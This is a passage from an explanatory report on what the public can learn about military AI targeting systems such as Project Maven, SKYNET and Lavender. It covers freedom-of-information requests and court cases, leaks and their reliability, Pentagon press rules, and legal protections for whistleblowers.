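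Restoring the testers is more urgent than publishing more of the inspectors' work, because the Pentagon can release a withheld report years later, but nobody can go back and test a weapon before its first use in combat. Publishing more would cost much less. The inspector general could start by disclosing, in an unclassified summary of the Maven evaluation, whether its one recommendation concerned accuracy, training or record-keeping.

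## What can the public obtain through information requests and the courts?

The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General finished an early evaluation of Project Maven in November 2019. The public listing for the report, *Evaluation of the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2019), contains only the title, the date, a note that the report is classified, and instructions for requesting it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). FOIA, which Congress passed in 1966, lets anyone request records from a federal agency without having a clearance or giving a reason. The agency must release whatever does not fall under one of nine exemptions. The law does not cover private companies, so records that only Palantir holds are usually out of reach.

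### From request to lawsuit

A requester must describe the records well enough for an official to find them. The agency then has 20 working days to decide, or 30 in unusual circumstances. If it refuses, the requester can appeal within the agency and then sue in federal court. A requester can also sue without appealing if the agency misses its deadline.

The Pentagon often misses the legal deadline for answering information requests. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Pentagon seeks extraordinary new power to evade transparency* reports that the department took more than 260 days on average to respond to complex requests last year, up over 30 percent from the year before. The department granted fewer than 17 percent of requests in full. The rest include requests it granted in part and requests for records that did not exist.

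Some requests take far longer. In 2021 the Federation of American Scientists found that requests from 2005 were still pending at the Defense Intelligence Agency. Suing can force an agency to act, but it may add years. In July 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected an appeal over records that the plaintiffs had requested in 2014 about the 2012 attack on Americans in Benghazi, Libya (D.C. Circuit, 2026).

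### The exemptions that matter for military AI

- Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, such as the false-alarm rate in the truck example. An agency can rely on it even after breaking some classification rules. Notice & Comment's *FOIA and Classification Procedures* (2025) describes a ruling that distinguished steps officials must take before a document counts as classified from duties that arise only afterwards.
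- Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. The National Security Act, for example, protects intelligence sources and methods. The judge asks only whether there is such a statute and whether it covers the records.
- Exemption 4 covers companies' trade secrets and confidential business information. Until June 2019, many courts required proof that release would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court then dropped that requirement, which made it easier to withhold accuracy figures that a supplier keeps private. The exemption should not cover results from the military's own tests, because the government did not obtain those from a company.
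- Exemption 5 covers internal drafts, legal advice and communications with the President. It doesn't normally cover emails between an agency and a supplier, as the news site The Intercept's *Appeal of Denial of Freedom of Information Act Request No. 18-F-0619* (2019) argued in a dispute over Maven.

If only part of a record is exempt, the agency must release the rest when it can reasonably separate the two. Someone who requested the truck report should therefore receive the test dates and the description of the method, with the false-alarm rate blacked out.

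### Why judges defer to agencies

In a FOIA lawsuit, only the government has read the documents. Since the Vaughn case in 1973, courts have often required agencies to produce a "Vaughn index", which lists each withheld document with the exemption and the reason for withholding it. The agency also files a declaration, a sworn statement by an official. The *Declaration of Ryan Watzel* (2026), for example, comes from a Justice Department lawyer who supervises responses to requests, and it relies partly on information from staff.

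By law, judges must decide for themselves whether an exemption applies, and they may read the documents in private. In national security cases, however, they usually accept an agency's declaration if it is detailed, its reasons are logical or plausible, and nothing in the record contradicts it. Judges know little about what an enemy could do with a particular fact, and they cannot undo a mistaken release.

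Deference makes sense for details such as which netting hides a launcher. It is riskier when a document is both sensitive and embarrassing, because a requester who has not read it cannot show that the official failed to mention the embarrassment. The mosaic argument is even harder to answer. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* lists the classification order's rule on compilations among the Pentagon's grounds for withholding records from the journalist Nick Turse.

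### Glomar responses and the drone cases

Sometimes an agency refuses to confirm or deny that it has any records. This is called a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in 1974 in a secret attempt to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. An agency may respond this way if the existence of the records is itself exempt from disclosure. For example, if the CIA told a requester that it had 40 classified documents about a secret targeting model, it would confirm that the model existed. A Glomar response leaves the requester with no index of withheld records to challenge. The D.C. Circuit (2025) upheld Glomar responses from six agencies to a privacy group's requests.

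Requesters can defeat a Glomar response by showing that the government has already officially acknowledged the information. Courts normally require the earlier disclosure to be as specific as the request and to match the information sought. A leak does not count as official acknowledgment, even if newspapers report it widely.

The nearest precedents for military AI come from cases about drone strikes. In 2010 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the CIA for records on the use of drones to kill particular people. The CIA gave a Glomar response, refusing to confirm or deny that it had such records, saying that any other answer would reveal whether it had an interest in drone strikes. In *ACLU v. CIA* (2013), the D.C. Circuit found this justification implausible because President Obama, his counterterrorism adviser and the CIA's director had all discussed the strikes in public. The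 court reasoned that the CIA clearly had an interest in the strikes even if it did not operate the drones itself, and that an intelligence agency with that interest would have records.

The ruling sent the case back to the lower court without requiring the CIA to release anything. There, the CIA had to admit that it had records but could still claim exemptions for them. In 2016 the appeals court let the agency withhold its data on individual strikes, including how many people had died.

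In *New York Times v. Department of Justice* (2014), the newspaper and the ACLU sought the government's legal justification for killing Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen whom the United States accused of planning attacks for al-Qaeda, in a 2011 drone strike in Yemen. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled that the government could no longer keep the legal analysis in a 2010 memo secret, because officials had publicly defended the legality of such strikes and the government had released a 16-page paper with similar reasoning. The court refused to apply rigidly the test that requested information must match what is already public, because a requester has little use for identical information.

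The court published the memo in June 2014 with intelligence and operational details removed. Readers learned why government lawyers thought they could lawfully approve the killing of a citizen, but not what intelligence the decision was based on.

Officials now discuss Maven so openly that a Glomar response about the program as a whole would probably fail. But in saying that it helped strike 13,000 targets, they have not acknowledged an error rate. The drone cases would therefore be more useful to a requester seeking legal opinions or rules of use than to one seeking test results. These rulings also haven't ended Glomar responses. The ACLU complained that the CIA gave one even after the Trump White House had publicly defended a raid in Yemen as an intelligence-gathering operation.

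### Requests for Maven records

On March 6, 2018, Sam Biddle, a reporter at The Intercept, asked the Pentagon for records of Project Maven's use of Google technology. Google was then helping the military analyze drone footage. The Intercept (2019) wanted to know, among other things, how often the software raised false alarms.

Almost a year later, the Pentagon replied that it had found about 5,000 pages and would release none of them. It relied mainly on Exemption 3 and a statute protecting "critical infrastructure security information." Congress passed that statute after the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that the Navy could not use a different exemption to withhold maps and data about explosives storage. The statute covers only unclassified information, so the Pentagon was not withholding the pages on the ground that they were classified.

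*Department of Defense Project Maven FOIA Determination* (Hershman, 2019) applied the statute to Maven's "infrastructure, technical, and program information." Lisa Hershman, then the Pentagon's acting chief management officer, argued that the records would show an adversary the strengths and weaknesses of the department's approach to AI. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists told The Intercept he doubted that everything in the 5,000 pages had to be withheld.

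Biddle appealed, then sued in May 2023 after the Pentagon had reconsidered the request several times and still refused. The docket for *Biddle v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2023), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, shows that the judge granted the government three extensions, none of which Biddle opposed. The court issued its *Memorandum Order* (2024) in September 2024, six and a half years after the request.

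Judge Timothy Kelly found the Pentagon's declaration too vague to justify withholding the records. The Pentagon had not explained how an "approach" to AI could be infrastructure, or what vulnerabilities the records would reveal. It had also asserted in only two sentences, without a supporting Vaughn index, that officials had checked every line and could separate out nothing meaningful for release. But Kelly did not order the Pentagon to release any pages. He let it try again and claim other exemptions because national security interests might be at stake.

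The case shows that courts' deference to agencies has limits, but also that an agency can keep withholding records after a court rejects its argument. Even if Biddle eventually wins, the pages will describe software from 2017 and early 2018.

Restrictions on Maven's records can also cover trivial details. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) includes a paragraph marked as controlled unclassified information (CUI) that lists the job titles of the people who monitor contracts, such as "Contracting Officer." These titles would be of little use to an enemy. Requesters have had more success with the National Security Commission on AI, where a lawsuit opened the commission's records.

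### The civilian-casualty files

Information requests have revealed much more about strikes than about software. The journalist Azmat Khan began requesting the military's civilian-casualty assessments in 2017 and sued to get them. The military released more than 1,300, covering reported civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018, and The New York Times published them in December 2021.

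Khan compared the files with evidence from about 100 strike sites and found that the military had missed or wrongly dismissed many deaths. Analysts had mistaken civilians for fighters, sometimes because they saw what they expected to see in ambiguous video. In other cases, the footage was too short to show who was inside a building. The released files recorded no findings of wrongdoing or disciplinary action. The reporting added to the pressure for the civilian-harm program that the Pentagon launched in 2022.

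These requests worked partly because the military had a separate assessment for each reported incident. It could black out the sensitive parts and release the rest, and Khan could check what remained by visiting the site. But like the file on al-Rawi's death, the assessments would not have established whether AI helped choose a target. FOIA does not require an agency to create new records.

### The boat-strike lawsuits

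Since September 2, 2025, American forces have attacked suspected drug boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. By the end of September 2026, the strikes had killed 234 people, according to the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026). The two main lawsuits seeking information test how much the courts will now make the Pentagon disclose about lethal operations, though neither is about AI.

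In one case, the ACLU and the Center for Constitutional Rights are seeking a memo on the legality of the strikes. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued the memo three days after the first attack. The government withheld all of it under Exemption 5 and claimed that Exemptions 1 and 3 also covered parts of it.

On September 30, 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer ruled that the Pentagon had adopted the memo as "working law," meaning it was following the memo as policy. Two of the government's claims under Exemption 5 therefore failed, because an agency may not keep the policies it follows secret by calling them advice. That left the government's claim of privilege for presidential communications. *Opinion & Order* (Engelmayer, 2026) explains that the government can lose this privilege by sharing a document beyond the President's close advisers for purposes other than advising the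 President. The judge ordered the government to tell the court privately who had seen the memo, when and why.

The government objected that even this would violate the separation of powers, an argument Engelmayer rejected as "baseless" on October 27. The ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration's Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes* lists another government declaration on November 10, an order from the judge about it a week later, and the government's reply the next day. The case was still undecided at that point.

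Engelmayer's reasoning could apply to military AI. If Pentagon lawyers advised that an officer must spend at least two minutes reviewing each of Maven's recommendations, and commanders adopted this as a rule, the rule would be working law. The Pentagon could not then withhold it merely as legal advice, though Exemption 1 could still protect any classified details.

The other suit seeks the full surveillance footage of three strikes, the first one and two that left survivors, at least initially (Savage, *New FOIA Lawsuit*). The New York Times, which had requested the footage, sued on November 10, 2025 (Varona, 2025, *NYT Sues DOD For Vids Of Strikes On Suspected Drug Boats*). In June 2026 the Pentagon told the court that it had withheld the footage to protect national security (Lotshaw, 2026, *Feds Say NYT Boat Strike Video Request Risks Security Harm*). Officials had already posted short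 clips of some strikes online, but a clip of an explosion does not show how long the military watched the boat or what it saw beforehand. An outsider would need that information to judge the decision to strike.

### The proposed exemption for unclassified information

In June 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for a new power to withhold CUI. Many CUI records have no FOIA exemption of their own, so an agency must currently find an exemption that fits before it can withhold them. The proposal, *Treatment Under Freedom of Information Act of Certain Department of Defense National Security Information*, would let the Secretary of Defense withhold a record that meets three conditions.

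The record must be controlled unclassified information (CUI), properly designated under an Obama administration order. But the text also lets the Secretary designate information as CUI, even while staff are still creating it. The Reporters Committee interprets this as a power to make almost anything CUI. A court might disagree because the text requires records to be "properly" designated.

The record must also be "national security information," a label the Secretary could apply. Its release would have to reveal vulnerabilities in defense operations or programs that an enemy could probably use to cause significant disruption or damage. This test closely resembles the statute in Biddle's case, except that the vulnerabilities would no longer have to be in "critical infrastructure." The change would remove one of Kelly's main objections, since Maven is clearly a defense program. A judge could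 still ask the Pentagon to identify the vulnerabilities.

Finally, the Secretary must determine that the public interest in release does not outweigh the harm to the Defense Department, so the Secretary could withhold a record if the two were equal. Judges probably would not reweigh them, because under Exemption 3 they mainly ask whether a statute covers the information.

The Pentagon argues that a single rule would be simpler and more consistent than the current mix of protections. It has a point, since an enemy could learn from an unclassified maintenance log where a model fails. But officials can already classify information about vulnerabilities, as long as they observe time limits and don't use classification to hide error or embarrassment. The Reporters Committee notes that the proposed exemption has neither safeguard. The public could request the Secretary's written reasons for each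 decision, much as The Intercept obtained Hershman's. State and local governments could not release covered records the Pentagon had shared with them, even if their own laws required it.

Congress rejected narrower versions of this exemption every year from 2015 until at least 2021, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In 2021 the Pentagon promised not to use the exemption too broadly for matters such as investigations and oversight of contractors. The 2026 proposal contains no such promise. At the end of July, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) and other groups urged four congressional committees to reject the proposal. The defense bill, the most likely way to enact it, had not become law by early December.

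### Lawsuits by people harmed in strikes

Relatives of people killed in an American strike can rarely use a lawsuit to obtain evidence, whereas someone injured by a faulty car can sue the manufacturer and demand its test results. The law generally bars claims against the government over wartime combat or injuries in foreign countries. Courts may also refuse to review military decisions they consider political. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit dismissed a case over two men killed by a drone in Yemen for this reason. Judge Janice Rogers Brown called congressional oversight "a joke," though she agreed with the result.

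The protection can extend to a weapon's manufacturer. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which used the computerized Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Relatives sued the government and companies that had built Aegis, but a federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992. The public's information about the software came from the Navy's own inquiry. Its unclassified report, published within two months of the shootdown, found that Aegis had supplied accurate data and that the crew had misinterpreted it.

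If a case survives these barriers, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of the lawsuit when disclosure could harm national security. The head of the responsible department must make the claim personally, and a judge must decide whether there is a reasonable danger of such harm. The Supreme Court recognized the privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after the widows of three civilians killed in an Air Force crash asked for the accident report. The Court allowed the Air Force to withhold the report, which the justices had not read. When the report became public decades later, it described an engine fire and maintenance failures but revealed little about the secret equipment on board.

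A successful state secrets claim removes evidence from a case and sometimes ends the case. In 1987 Iraqi missiles hit the American frigate *Stark* and killed 37 sailors. Families sued General Dynamics, the maker of the ship's Phalanx gun, arguing that the gun was defective. The Phalanx is designed to detect and shoot down missiles automatically. Two federal appeals courts dismissed the suits in 1991 and 1992 because the families could not prove a defect without secret information about the weapon's design and performance. A family suing Palantir over Maven would need the same kinds of evidence.

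The government can also defeat a case by keeping secret whether it targeted the person. In 2017 the journalists Ahmad Zaidan and Bilal Abdul Kareem sued over their alleged inclusion on an American kill list. Zaidan cited leaked documents in which a program that analyzed phone data had flagged him as a suspected terrorist. A judge ruled that this did not show he was on a kill list. Kareem's claim went forward until the government invoked the state secrets privilege in 2019. An appeals court later ruled that he had not plausibly shown that the United States was responsible for the attacks he described.

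The ACLU and the Center for Constitutional Rights are suing on behalf of two families from Trinidad and Tobago whose relatives died in a boat strike. The case may depend partly on whether the campaign counts as a war, because immunity for combat applies only in wartime.

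## Why does so much public knowledge of algorithmic targeting come from leaks?

Through lawsuits, audits and hearings, the public has obtained legal memos, management reports and civilian-casualty files, but very few figures on how often targeting software is wrong. Most people who know those figures hold security clearances or work for the suppliers, and would risk prosecution or dismissal by revealing them. Much of what outsiders know therefore comes from a few insiders who took that risk.

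### SKYNET and 55 million phones

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a large collection of the agency's secret files. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces 20 Top Secret slides from June 2012 about an experiment in Pakistan. The NSA wanted to find al-Qaeda couriers from phone records alone, by looking for phones that moved and made calls the way couriers' phones did.

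Analysts started with seven phones they believed couriers used. They trained a model to tell six of them from 100,000 randomly chosen Pakistani phones, which they treated as ordinary, and checked whether it could pick out the seventh. They repeated this with each of the seven held out in turn. At a setting that missed half the couriers, the model wrongly flagged 0.18 percent of ordinary phones. The analysts then added phone numbers from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier," and the false-alarm rate fell to 0.008 percent.

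Both rates sound tiny, but the NSA was scoring about 55 million phone identifiers:

- At 0.18 percent, the model would wrongly flag about 99,000 phones, a figure that Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* also worked out.
- At 0.008 percent, it would wrongly flag about 4,400.

The slides give no estimate of how many couriers there were. If there were 200, each with one phone, the model would find 100 of them. About one flagged phone in 1,000 would belong to a courier at the higher rate, and about one in 45 at the lower rate. Nearly everyone flagged would be innocent, because ordinary phones far outnumber couriers' phones.

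The analysts looked at only the 500 flagged phones with the highest scores and found that the NSA was already monitoring 21 of them, which they took as a sign that the method worked. The other 479 could have been new suspects or mistakes. Among phones that had traveled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, the Al Jazeera journalist who later sued over his alleged place on a kill list. The slide labeled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden, and a reporter who meets militants may well have travel patterns similar to a courier's.

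The test also included only seven known phones, so finding one more or one fewer changes the miss rate by 14 percentage points. Jim Treinen, a researcher at the security company ProtectWise, told SC Magazine that so little training data could make the results look too good.

The SKYNET slides describe a search for leads and do not mention any strikes. Benton Institute's *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* summarizes a 2016 commentary that went much further. SC Magazine's verdict on the claim in that title was "probably not." The NSA has never publicly explained what it did with the results of the search.

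### The Drone Papers and Google's part in Maven

In October 2015 The Intercept published the Drone Papers, a set of secret military documents about strikes in Afghanistan, Yemen and Somalia. They came from Daniel Hale, a former Air Force analyst whom the government later prosecuted. The documents described how people chose targets, often from phone signals, and did not concern machine learning. During five months of an operation in Afghanistan, nearly 90 percent of the people killed in airstrikes were not the intended targets. The military recorded unidentified dead as enemies unless evidence later showed otherwise. The Defense Department said it did not comment on the details of classified reports.

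The 90 percent figure includes some fighters killed beside a target, so it is not the share of civilians among the dead, though people often repeat it as such. Nobody can work out the civilian share from these documents because of how the military counted the dead. The same counting rule would spoil any attempt to measure a targeting model's accuracy, because the military would record a wrongly chosen victim as a success.

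The next major disclosure came from Google employees. In March 2018 the technology site Gizmodo reported that Google was helping Project Maven analyze drone footage and that some of its staff were upset about it. The Pentagon had announced Maven the year before, but neither side had publicized Google's role. Google confirmed the work and said that the software flagged images for human review and was for "non-offensive uses only." Thousands of employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw. Leaked emails then showed that Google executives expected the work to grow to as much as $250 million a year, though staff had heard that the contract was worth $9 million. In June Google said it would not renew the contract.

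These leaks revealed who was building Maven and for how much money, but not how well it worked. The Intercept has tried to learn that through its records request.

### The Gospel and Lavender

In November 2023 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, described the Gospel, an AI system that the Israeli military was using to recommend buildings to bomb in Gaza. A former intelligence officer quoted in The Conversation called it "a mass assassination factory." The military had already spoken about the system, saying that it quickly identified enemy fighters and equipment while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). By mid-December Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza.

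In *‘Lavender’*, the journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) revealed a second system, which marked people instead of buildings. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war told him about it. Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, such as their communication patterns, and rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people.

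The officers said that about two weeks into the war, the army approved wide use of these lists without requiring anyone to examine the intelligence behind each name. One officer spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to make sure it was a man. Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when a marked man entered his family's home.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied most of this in a reply to The Guardian, which had published its own report on Lavender. The IDF said it used no AI system to identify terrorists or predict who was one, and that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts had to verify each target independently and that commanders weighed the expected harm to civilians for each strike. It denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. But Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024)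 points out that the military does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. The dispute is mainly about what the software decides and how carefully people check it.

### What a 10 percent error rate meant

Abraham's sources said that Lavender was wrong about 10 percent of the time, which would be 3,700 of 37,000 people. The figure is an estimate from a manual check of several hundred names. If the army checked 300 names at random, the true rate could easily have been between about 6.6 and 13.4 percent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

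An error here meant that the person marked did not belong to Hamas's military wing. The sources' examples included police officers, civil defense workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people using a phone that a militant used to own. But Abraham also describes the check as a test of "affiliation with Hamas," a looser standard. Someone who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defense workers. If the checkers also treated those workers as affiliated with Hamas, they would have counted marking one as correct, and the real number of errors would be higher than the check found.

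The rate also applied to one setting of the software. An officer whom Abraham calls B. said the army lowered the threshold on days without enough targets. A lower threshold would usually bring in more doubtful cases, so the 10 percent rate found in the sample may not hold for the 37,000 names marked at the peak.

Many deaths would not count as errors. Two of the sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. If a bomb killed one real militant and 15 neighbors, Lavender's identification would have been correct. The figure would also exclude cases in which the system marked the right man but the army bombed a house he had left. The 3,700 is not a count of people killed either, since the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list.

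In its reply, the IDF does not address the 10 percent figure or offer another one. If Lavender is only a database, as the IDF says, it has no error rate of this kind, though its entries could still be wrong.

### Microsoft and the reports of 2026

In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's main electronic spying agency, was storing a vast archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service. Their reporting relied on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli military intelligence. Some sources said that officers had used the calls to help choose bombing targets in Gaza. The Israeli military replied that Microsoft was not storing or processing data for it.

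In May, Microsoft said it had found no evidence of anyone using its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the August report it opened another review, and in September it said it had found evidence supporting parts of the story, including the Israeli defense ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. It then cut off some services to a unit of the ministry. Microsoft reviewed its own business records without looking at the customer's data, so it could confirm the storage but not the claim about bombing.

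The disclosures of 2026 have mostly been press reports citing anonymous officials. The Intercept's *Trump's AI-Powered World Wars* cites Wall Street Journal reporting that American forces used Anthropic's model Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and then in strikes on Iran. The Washington Post reported that the model helped select and rank targets in Iran and simulated how battles might turn out. Sam Biddle, the reporter who sued for the Maven records, said it was unclear what these simulations were or how accurate they were. The leaked findings on the Minab school strike are more specific, but they also lack an error rate for the software.

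### How far can leaks be trusted?

It helps to count the witnesses to each claim in the Lavender story separately. Four of the six officers gave the figure of 37,000, two described the allowance for civilian deaths, and one mentioned the 20 seconds. The Guardian's report adds no witnesses because, as The Conversation notes, it used the same sources. A later article in the London Review of Books is more useful here because its writer did new interviews.

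Anonymous sources may have reasons to exaggerate. An officer who feels guilty about a bombing may prefer to blame the machine, and one who opposes the war may pick the worst examples. But some of Abraham's sources defended the system. B. trusted the software more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago," and another source said that in wartime it was worth accepting errors about junior militants to save analysts' time. People who defend a system have little reason to invent its faults, which makes the story more credible.

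Even an honest source may know only part of a system. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a name may not know whether another team has already studied it. The sources and the IDF could also both be right if the written directives required an independent check but officers under pressure skipped it.

Reporters can reduce these doubts by comparing what their sources say with what officials have said elsewhere. The Guardian did this for the Gospel, using both interviews and little-noticed military statements. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of Unit 8200's AI center. The lecturer described a tool that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said the army ranked the results and set a threshold. The army had used it in 2021 to find commanders of Hamas missile squads. The commander of Unit 8200 had also recommended building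 such a machine in a book he published under a pen name.

The lecture is hard to reconcile with the IDF's statement that it does not use AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It is good evidence that a system like Lavender existed, but it does not support the claims about careless checking, and the lecturer stressed that people made the final decisions. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of the military's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. This is a reason to doubt the tools' results, but it doesn't show how often they are wrong.

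Leaked documents don't depend on anyone's memory, but they can be selective and out of date. In the SKYNET slides, people who hoped to continue the project were presenting it to colleagues, and such presentations tend to show the best results. The slides were also nearly three years old when The Intercept published them, and Popular Science noted that the NSA might have improved or dropped the method since then. Maven has changed even more since Google's staff objected to it in 2018.

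Leaks also tend to be about scandals, since few people will risk prison to reveal that a model performed as expected. Outsiders therefore hear about the worst systems, or ordinary systems at their worst, and have nothing to compare them with. None of Abraham's sources said how often human analysts wrongly identified a militant before Lavender. The software made things worse if analysts were wrong 5 percent of the time, but it was more accurate than they were if they were wrong 20 percent of the time. Even then, it may have led to more wrongful deaths because it produced so many more targets.

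Companies have confirmed more than governments have. Google acknowledged its work on Maven within hours, and Microsoft eventually accepted part of the Unit 8200 story. Employees and customers of both companies were demanding answers. Armed forces have generally confirmed only that a system exists and what it is for. No independent body has tested the error rates for SKYNET or Lavender, which are the two most widely quoted figures in this field.

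### Do leaks cost lives?

Officials argue that leaks warn the enemy, expose informants and make allies reluctant to share intelligence. The SKYNET case shows how a leak could warn the enemy. In companion slides that The Intercept also published, the NSA listed behavior it considered suspicious, including frequently swapping SIM cards, often switching a phone off, and using it only for incoming calls. A courier who read the list could keep one SIM card, leave the phone on and make occasional calls. The public could have understood the problem of false alarms without this list.

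There is much less evidence of deaths. After Chelsea Manning, an Army analyst, gave hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents to WikiLeaks in 2010, senior officials warned that the site might be responsible for deaths. At Manning's sentencing in 2013, the general who had led the Pentagon's damage review could not name anyone killed because of the release. The House Intelligence Committee said in 2016 that Snowden had done "tremendous damage," but much of the supporting detail is secret. In Hale's case, prosecutors said leaked documents had turned up in an online collection meant to help Islamic State fighters avoid detection. That shows an enemy found the documents useful, but not that anyone died as a result.

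Leaks may still do harm. If a militant stops using a phone because of a leak, the agency loses a source of warnings and may never know which attack those warnings would have prevented. Officials who do know may be unable to say so without revealing more. But they also have an interest in overstating the damage, and the public cannot check their claims, as with the mosaic argument. No government appears to have publicly linked a particular death to a leak about algorithmic targeting.

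The harm also depends on what the leaker chose to take and reveal. Google's employees revealed a contract, which gave an enemy almost nothing to use on a battlefield. Snowden took far more than anyone needed to start a debate about surveillance, and let journalists decide what was safe to print. Reporters can ask officials which details are dangerous before they publish, but they cannot always tell whether the officials are right.

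### The Pentagon's press rules

In October 2025 the Pentagon began requiring reporters who work in its building to sign a document warning that they could lose their passes if officials "reasonably determined" that they posed a security or safety risk. Portnoy (2026) reported for ABC News that the grounds included unauthorized disclosure of information that might be sensitive even if it was unclassified. Asking unauthorized staff for such information could also count against a reporter. Singh (2026) reported in *US appeals court keeps in place Pentagon’s escort policy for journalists* that only one of the 56 news outlets in the Pentagon Press Association agreed to sign. Reporters from the others gave up their passes.

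The New York Times sued in December 2025. The government argued that the policy was reasonable and necessary for national security, Queen reported for Reuters. On March 20, 2026, Judge Paul Friedman ruled that the policy violated the First Amendment by discriminating against journalists for their views, and the Fifth Amendment by not making clear when a reporter could lose a pass. He ordered the Pentagon to restore the passes of seven Times journalists.

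The Pentagon then issued a revised policy, closed a workspace that reporters had used, and required official escorts inside the building. On April 9 Friedman found that this violated the March order. The Pentagon's spokesman replied that the department remained committed to press access while keeping the building secure, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Rebukes Hegseth, Says Pentagon Violated Court Order*.

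The Pentagon has done better on appeal. The Reporters Committee's *Federal judge* (2026) notes that on April 27 an appeals panel temporarily let the escort rule continue, saying the rule served important national security interests. Friedman halted the rule again in June. On July 16 an appeals panel reversed that decision too, finding that the government would probably succeed in arguing that an escort rule for all journalists was not severe enough to count as retaliation against the Times. The full appeal was still to come.

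A reporter with an escort cannot easily speak privately with an officer. That may prevent some leaks, but it would not have stopped the disclosures described here. Snowden met journalists in Hong Kong, Google's employees contacted them from California, and Abraham's sources were in Israel. The rules are more likely to hinder the ordinary questioning that reporters use to check a leak or learn something without one. The CENTCOM official who linked Maven to the 2024 strikes in Iraq and Syria, for example, was speaking on the record.

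CENTCOM may now be refusing to answer some reporters at all. *The Intercept Sues U.S. Military Over Iran Casualty Tally and Blacklist* (Valdez, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a CENTCOM spokesman threatened to put Nick Turse of The Intercept on "a list of people to disregard" for calling too often about American casualties. CENTCOM later denied that such a list existed, but an unnamed official told Turse that Hegseth's office had a standing order not to deal with him. For now, the main evidence of that order is this official's anonymous account. The Intercept and the Freedom of the Press Foundation sued on November 16 for records about the list.

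## What protects, and what punishes, an insider who reports a problem?

An American insider who finds a fault in a secret AI system can lawfully report it, but only to certain officials and members of Congress. The list of recipients and the remedies for retaliation depend on whether the insider works for the armed forces, an intelligence agency or a company. Most of the laws protect reports of the same five kinds of problem:

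- a violation of a law, rule or regulation
- gross mismanagement
- a gross waste of funds
- an abuse of authority
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety

Insiders don't have to be right, as long as they reasonably believe their information shows one of the five kinds of problem. But a model's unreliability may not clearly fit any of them.

### Service members

Section 1034 of Title 10 gives soldiers the widest choice of what to report. It bans retaliation for lawful communication with a member of Congress or an inspector general on any subject. Soldiers may also report to commanders, auditors or military investigators, but the law protects those reports only if they concern a problem the statute lists.

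Section 1034 protects only lawful communications. *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024) explains that the section, unlike the main law for intelligence staff, has no procedure for handling classified information. A soldier who emails a Secret error rate to a congressional office over the ordinary internet could therefore lose the law's protection.

An inspector general investigates complaints of reprisal, and the civilian head of the soldier's service decides how to respond. Soldiers can also ask a records board to remove a bad evaluation. Courts have held that soldiers cannot sue over the reprisal, though judges can review the board's decision and usually defer to it. Retaliation is also a crime under military law, but prosecutors must prove that the offender meant to retaliate or to discourage a report.

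The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most civilian Pentagon staff outside the intelligence agencies, including weapons testers. They can appeal to an independent board and then to a federal court.

### Intelligence staff

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gives intelligence employees and contractors a way to report an "urgent concern" to Congress. An urgent concern can be a serious problem or deficiency in an intelligence activity, but not a difference of opinion about policy. The complaint goes first to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. If it is, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees.

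If the inspector general rejects the complaint or passes it on inaccurately, the employee may go to the committees directly. But the employee must first notify the agency head and follow that person's security instructions. Courts cannot review how the agency handles any of these steps.

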